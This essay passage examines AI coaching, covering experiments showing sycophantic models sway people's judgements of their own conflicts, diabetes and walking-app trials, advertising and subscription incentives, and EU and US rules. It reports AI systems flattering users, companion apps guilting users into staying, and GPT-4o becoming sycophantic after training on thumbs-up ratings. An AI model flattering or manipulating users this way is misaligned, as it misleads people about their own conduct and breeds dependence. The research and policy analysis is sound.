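An experiment can also show whether an AI changes how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

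The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers told the AI to treat the actions of a randomly chosen half of the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and those of the other half as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". These instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

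People who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts, and were similar whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of the participants who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

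Participants trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". Its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason participants felt less need to make amends.

The experiments had no neutral AI, so the gap could come from flattery, criticism or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. It is also unclear which group judged the real conflicts more accurately, because the conflicts were ambiguous and the AI had only one side's account. Some people who became more willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

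Even so, this is the strongest evidence that AI can give people judgements that are not their own. The AI was randomly assigned to take a participant's side or not, so its verdict didn't depend on who was right, yet people's opinions of their own conduct moved towards it. Biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions in a similar way, but on public issues rather than their own behaviour. If Nadia's coach flattered her, it would tell her that her brother deserved the angry message, and if it always favoured calm, it could persuade her that she was at fault when she wasn't. The experiments measured opinions immediately, so we don't know how long either effect would last.

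### Coaches for diabetes and walking

Most of the evidence that AI coaching benefits people comes from health, where people often sign up because they already have a goal. When they do, a coach that helps them reach it also helps them act on their own values.

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 368 American adults who were overweight and had prediabetes (raised blood sugar that is not yet diabetes). The researchers referred half to an AI-led app that came with a digital scale, and half to a programme with remote human coaches. To succeed, participants had to stay out of the diabetic range for a year and meet one of three goals: lose enough weight, lose a smaller amount and exercise regularly, or lower their blood sugar by a set amount.

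In the AI group, 31.7 per cent succeeded, compared with 31.9 per cent of those referred to human coaches. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points, a generous margin that is almost half of the human coaches' success rate. The data ruled out a shortfall of more than about 8 points. The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

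The AI's main advantage was that more people completed its programme. The review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 63.9 per cent of the AI group did so, compared with 50.3 per cent of the group with human coaches. Since no more people succeeded in the AI group, the human coaches may have achieved more with each person who stayed.

The trial had no group without coaching, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded alone. An earlier trial compared an automated programme called Alive-PD with usual care. According to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell over six months by 0.26 percentage points in the programme group and 0.18 points in the usual-care group. The 0.08-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half of the 0.2-point fall that counted towards success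 in the later trial.

It is also unclear how much the diabetes app's coaching helped. Its notifications are among the closest things to continuous coaching that anyone has tested for a year. They arrived unprompted, drew on the user's location, calendar and movement, and adapted to how the user responded. But when Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) asked 128 participants what had helped them, in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, only 29 per cent agreed that the notifications had, and slightly more disagreed. Half said that the scale had helped. A scale shows people a measurement and leaves them to decide what to do about it, so these answers fit the view that the kind of help matters. They are only opinions, though, and people may not notice what influences them.

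A six-week study tested HeartSteps, an app that encouraged people to walk, with 44 users. Several times a day, the app randomly selected whether to send each user a suggestion suited to their circumstances. The researchers then compared the number of steps people took in the next half hour with and without a suggestion. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports that at the start of the study, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, more than doubling the usual number. Averaged over the whole study, it added only 59 steps, or about half a minute of walking. Suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect.

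*Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* describes a six-week trial with 93 students. A message initially added 729 steps to a student's day, but this effect also shrank over time.

If people get used to prompts and start to ignore them, a continuous coach may have less power than its critics or defenders assume. Nadia might find the earpiece uncanny in January and barely notice it by March. But walking prompts are much simpler than a conversation with a current AI model, which can vary what it says and answer objections. Following them also takes effort, whereas having a message to her brother written for her saves effort. She might ignore the suggestion to walk home and still send the message the coach wrote.

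### What remains when coaching stops

A shrinking effect could also mean that people had learned to walk without the prompts, which would make the app a boost in Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's sense. HeartSteps compared moments with a prompt to moments without one, so the difference would shrink whether people had learned to walk unprompted or had started ignoring the prompts. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether people walked more at the moments without a prompt, and whether they continued to do so after the study.

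The diabetes trial leaves a similar question open because it measured success at the end of the 12-month programme, not a year after people had stopped using the app. Many had nearly stopped opening it by the end of the programme. The typical participant in Lalani and colleagues' analysis used it on 98 of about 330 days, and less as the year went on. Some may have learned what they needed in the first months, while others may have lost interest. The odds of success were about two and a half times as high for the third of participants who used the app most as for the third who used it least, but losing weight may also have encouraged people to use it.

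Changes in Nadia's steps and blood sugar are easy to check, because anyone can measure them again after she stops using the coach. To learn whether she had been acting by her own values, researchers would have to record what she cared about before she got the coach, then take the coach away for a month and show her a sample of the messages she had sent. They would also have to tell her what her brother had been doing on those days, because she can't regret a mistake she doesn't know about. Researchers don't seem to have done this yet with users of any AI coach.

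## Whose goals the coach serves and how easily people can stop

If a month without the earpiece showed Nadia that her coach had been leading her away from her own values, she would want to change it or give it up. Defenders of coaching tend to assume that she could, and that the coach was working for her, but critics doubt both assumptions. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, points out that AI agents owe their users no duty of loyalty and argues that companies make their products costly or inconvenient to resist.

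Whose goals a coach serves and how easily people can stop using it are separate problems. Nadia could quickly drop a coach that kept selling her things, if she noticed, but one that served her perfectly could still be very hard to give up, as the Whispering Earring was.

### How the maker's income can bend advice

Advertising can bias a coach's advice without making any single suggestion bad. Suppose Nadia's coach scores restaurants by how much she is likely to enjoy them. One scores 80 out of 100 and pays the coach's maker nothing, while another scores 76 and pays $3 per booking. If the coach adds two points for every dollar, it recommends the second restaurant, 82 to 80. Nadia enjoys the evening and suspects nothing. Over 100 such evenings, the maker earns $300 by sending her to slightly worse dinners.

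This example is invented, but companies have started to combine advertising with AI conversations. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which adverts to show them. OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and promised to keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. If OpenAI keeps that promise, the restaurant problem doesn't arise, but users can't easily check whether it does.

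Rosenberg imagines advertising through augmented-reality glasses. A man wearing them sits in a coffeehouse, and they show him a realistic couple at the next table chatting about how happy they are with their new car. When his pupils indicate interest in the engine, the couple talk more about it. This is conjecture, and no company is known to sell such advertising.

With a subscription, the maker earns nothing extra from the restaurant, but it profits from keeping Nadia even if she no longer needs the coach. Suppose she pays $15 a month. She might cancel after six months, having paid $90, if the coach taught her to handle her brother, but stay for two years and pay $360 if it kept writing her messages. If the maker tests both versions and keeps the more profitable one, it will choose the version that writes her messages, without anyone having decided to leave her unskilled. The teaching version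 would earn as much only if each customer who left satisfied brought in three new customers who also stayed for six months.

The best-documented example of this incentive comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye. In more than a third of them, the app replied with pressure to stay, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people talking for longer but also made them more inclined to abandon the app altogether. That gives companies some reason to limit these tactics, at least when users can recognise them.

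An employer or health plan that pays for the coach has other interests. Nadia and whoever pays both gain if she walks more and sleeps better. But a health plan might also save money if the coach encouraged her to wait and see about a sore knee, and an employer might prefer a coach that helped her accept late shifts to one that helped her refuse them. Both cases are conjecture, but they are worth considering because Nadia could not respond by cancelling a subscription that someone else pays for.

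### Why immediate approval is a poor guide

Even a company that wanted to please only its users could end up with a coach that doesn't serve their interests if it trained the coach on their immediate reactions. A user can rate a reply within seconds, but she may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good. She also rarely learns what would have happened with different advice.

Suppose a company tests two replies to people who are angry with a relative. Of those who get a flattering reply, 80 per cent give it a thumbs-up, but only 50 per cent still approve of it a month later. Of those who get a franker reply, 60 per cent approve at first and 75 per cent a month later. If the company trains its model only on the first ratings, the model will learn to flatter.

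Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The Claude study similarly found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

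### Four obstacles to stopping

The simplest obstacle to stopping a coach is a setting that people can't find. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes how Apple's Workout Buddy suddenly began offering encouragement during a workout. Selland had apparently agreed to it by clicking through a screen while updating the phone, and then spent much of the next few workouts looking for the off switch. The switch was in an app on the watch and applied to only one type of exercise at a time, so turning the voice off for weightlifting left it on for the elliptical trainer.

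This is one annoyed customer's account of a fairly harmless product. Selland also tried Meta's Muse and disconnected it almost immediately, so not every agent is hard to leave. Such settings would be easy for companies to fix, and for regulators to check that they had.

An off switch doesn't help much if Nadia can no longer manage without the coach. Margondai and colleagues distinguish between being in a position to decide and being competent to decide. Nadia could recover the first within minutes or hours by switching off the coach and deliberately thinking for herself again, but rebuilding lost competence takes sustained practice. They expect people to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. But Nadia would have to deal with her brother in the meantime, and if the first few conversations went badly, she might turn the coach back on.

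Margondai and colleagues propose that AI systems include a "recovery mechanism", which would stop the advice when the user asks, give her a quiet period to think and then hand the decision back to her. If the system had weakened her ability to decide, its makers would continue to share responsibility for the result until she recovered that ability. This would give the user more support than an off switch, but the researchers acknowledge that no design has yet been shown to prevent long-term loss of skill.

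Competition can keep people using coaches even when they would all prefer that nobody had one. Suppose Nadia and a colleague are competing for a promotion that each values at 100 points, and using a coach subtracts 5 points for money spent and practice lost. Without coaches, each has an even chance, worth 50 points. If only one of them has a coach, that person's chance rises to 60 per cent and the other's falls to 40. If both have one, the chances are even again and each is left with 45 points. Both would be better off if they gave up their coaches together, but if Nadia gives hers up alone, she drops to 40 points.

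Rosenberg expects this situation when he predicts that people without AI glasses will be at a disadvantage. It depends on people competing for a fixed prize. If coaching made both colleagues better at their jobs, the gain could easily outweigh the 5 points. Nadia also isn't competing for a prize when she writes to her brother.

The last obstacle is that Nadia may no longer want to stop. The philosopher Jon Elster called a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what the person can get, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Nadia can no longer write a difficult message herself, she may conclude that doing so was never worth the effort. Margondai and colleagues' "preference inversion" is an extreme version, in which the person also denies having lost anything.

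But people also change their minds for good reasons, and Nadia may have tried living with and without the coach and found that she prefers having it. John Christman, another philosopher, proposed looking at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process. Suppose Nadia learned from the coach's records that it praised her whenever she accepted its wording and sent no messages for a day whenever she wrote her own. If she would object to that, she has a reason to distrust her fondness for the coach.

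### What one click can cover

When Nadia set up the coach in January, she could agree to what she understood then, such as interruptions when she seemed angry, but not to a commission the maker introduced in June. It is also doubtful whether her consent covers effects that nobody could have described to her in January, such as a gradual change in what she thinks a good sister does.

Asking her again every week would not solve this, because she would soon click "accept" without reading. It would be better to ask again only when something important changes, such as who pays for the advice, what it aims at or what data it uses. If she ignored the question, the old arrangement would continue or the new feature would stay off. EU data protection law requires that withdrawing consent to data processing be as easy as giving it. By that standard, if she can start the coach with one tap, she should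 be able to silence it just as easily, without having to wait several workouts.

Even when people renew their consent, the coach may have shaped the preferences behind that decision. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning some people a coach that favours calm and others one that favours frankness. If, after a year, 80 per cent of each group approved of their own coach's style and disliked the other, their approval would mostly show that people come to like what they are used to. If both groups preferred calm, that would be much better evidence that calm suited them.

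Nadia can't run that experiment on herself, but she could write down in January what would count as failure. She might decide to stop if she was seeing her brother less often, or if she felt unable to ring him without the earpiece. The coach would have had no part in writing this standard, though she may later have good reasons to revise it.

Another approach is to judge the influence itself and rely less on how the user feels about it afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* proposes a standard of "cognitive integrity". People should in principle be able to notice an influence, evaluate it against their own goals and contest it, and the system should not use its knowledge of their weaknesses to bypass their deliberation. A coach could fail this standard even if its user was happy with it.

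### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI in Europe since February 2025, so Radsch's claim that there are no clear restrictions on how companies can interfere with people's mental autonomy is too strong there. But the prohibition is narrow. It applies only when all four conditions listed in the guidelines that the European Commission published that month are met. The table shows how they apply to the coach's undisclosed commission on a gift, and to the guidelines' example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water.

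| Condition | Hidden commission | Dangerous exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use | Yes | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably | Yes |
| Their aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Perhaps | Yes |
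| This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | No | Yes |

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

In some respects the prohibition is broader than many philosophical accounts of manipulation. It covers unintended manipulation, and the guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques by gaming the human feedback it trains on. It also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. However, the prohibition doesn't apply if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

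Most everyday coaching would fall outside it too, mainly because of the fourth condition. The main kinds of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic; loss of skill is not among them. Short-lived or reversible effects are less likely to be significant, and Nadia's overpriced gift and hour's delay on the bus fall far below the threshold. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up over time, so a lawyer might argue that years of small pushes had left someone anxious and dependent, but it would be difficult to prove that the coach caused it.

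The guidelines call for reading the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. In early 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had yet announced any enforcement of the prohibitions.

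### Rules on the way in Europe, and in some US states

The EU may adopt a lower threshold. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Article 10 does not require significant harm, so it might well cover the hidden commission. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

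Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This matters for coaching because a coach may influence Nadia all day without selling her anything. Sibony and colleagues also welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and being tired on a bus probably wouldn't qualify.

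*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) is more critical. The proposal would ban ten deceptive designs, including deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. But for features that encourage excessive use, including certain AI interactions, it would mostly require an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Of the consultation respondents who supported action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted consumers to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where people face so many inconvenient choices that they blame the law.

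The proposal would ban adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data, which could stop a coach using Nadia's medical records to sell to her. The Commission's preferred option had also included a more general ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the final text leaves it out.

Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A coach like Nadia's might fit that description. Its maker would then have to remind her regularly that she is not talking to a human and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements and adds reminders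 to take breaks for users the company knows to be minors.

Neither law would help Nadia much, because she already knows that her coach is a machine and wants to know whether it serves her interests. A 2025 Utah law is more relevant. It requires mental-health chatbots to label adverts and disclose sponsors, and bars their makers from targeting adverts at users based on what they tell the chatbot. But it applies only to chatbots that offer something like therapy.

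### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models' behaviour that, on paper, go further than the law. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section discouraging behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

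Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude permits influence only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence or appealing to emotions in ways that are accurate and relevant. Influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against its users' basic interests.

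Under these rules, a coach could write Nadia's refund request, and it should help her learn to deal with her brother if she has asked for that. But if the coach has shaped what she would endorse, the reliance test protects her no better than renewed consent does.

The main objection is that a company can change its own rules, and its models may not follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The published rule gave outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to, and OpenAI withdrew the update, but no user could have enforced the rule.

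### A ban on feedback loops, or a duty of loyalty

Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which an AI adjusts its tactics to become more persuasive. He would also stop companies from storing records of people's behaviour, limit their use of emotional data, and require AI sales agents to disclose when they are promoting something and who is paying for it.

The ban would apply to the coffeehouse couple, but it could also apply to a good coach. If Nadia asks for help to walk more, she is asking the coach to persuade her, and it will do that better if it tracks what works. The limit on storage has a similar drawback, since a coach that kept no records could not remind her of the resolution she made in January. A narrower ban could cover only loops that serve someone other than the user. Regulators would then have to establish whose goal a loop serves, which is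 also the central question for a duty of loyalty.

Trustees and lawyers already owe a duty of loyalty. Jack Balkin, an American legal scholar, proposed in the 2010s that companies holding people's personal data should owe those people a similar duty, and Radsch wants the law to require AI agents to act in their users' best interests. A duty of loyalty would cover cases that the AI Act does not, because a trustee who takes a secret profit has to give it up even if the beneficiary lost nothing. The coach's maker would breach the duty by hiding its commission on the gift, even if Nadia's brother loved it.

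Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a legal duty of loyalty to users is hard to reconcile with a business that depends on advertising. Directors of these companies also have duties to shareholders, who profit when users spend more time and reveal more data than is good for them. If courts enforced loyalty to users strictly, the companies would have to change their business, and if they didn't, the duty would give users false comfort. Supporters of the duty may want the first outcome for coaching, since a coach's maker could charge for advice and give up commissions.

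A duty of loyalty is harder to apply when Nadia's own wishes conflict. On the bus she wants to send the angry message, in January she wanted peace, and next year she may wish she had been more honest. A lawyer can usually ask a client what she wants and follow her instructions, but a coach that speaks before Nadia asks must first decide which of her wishes to serve. The duty can stop the maker from putting its own interests ahead of hers, but it doesn't determine which of her wishes should come first.

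It would also do little for her brother. A lawyer's loyalty to a client does not extend to the other side, so a coach completely loyal to her could still search his old messages for whatever makes him give in. But lawyers are not allowed to lie to their opponents, and a law on coaching could borrow that rule too.
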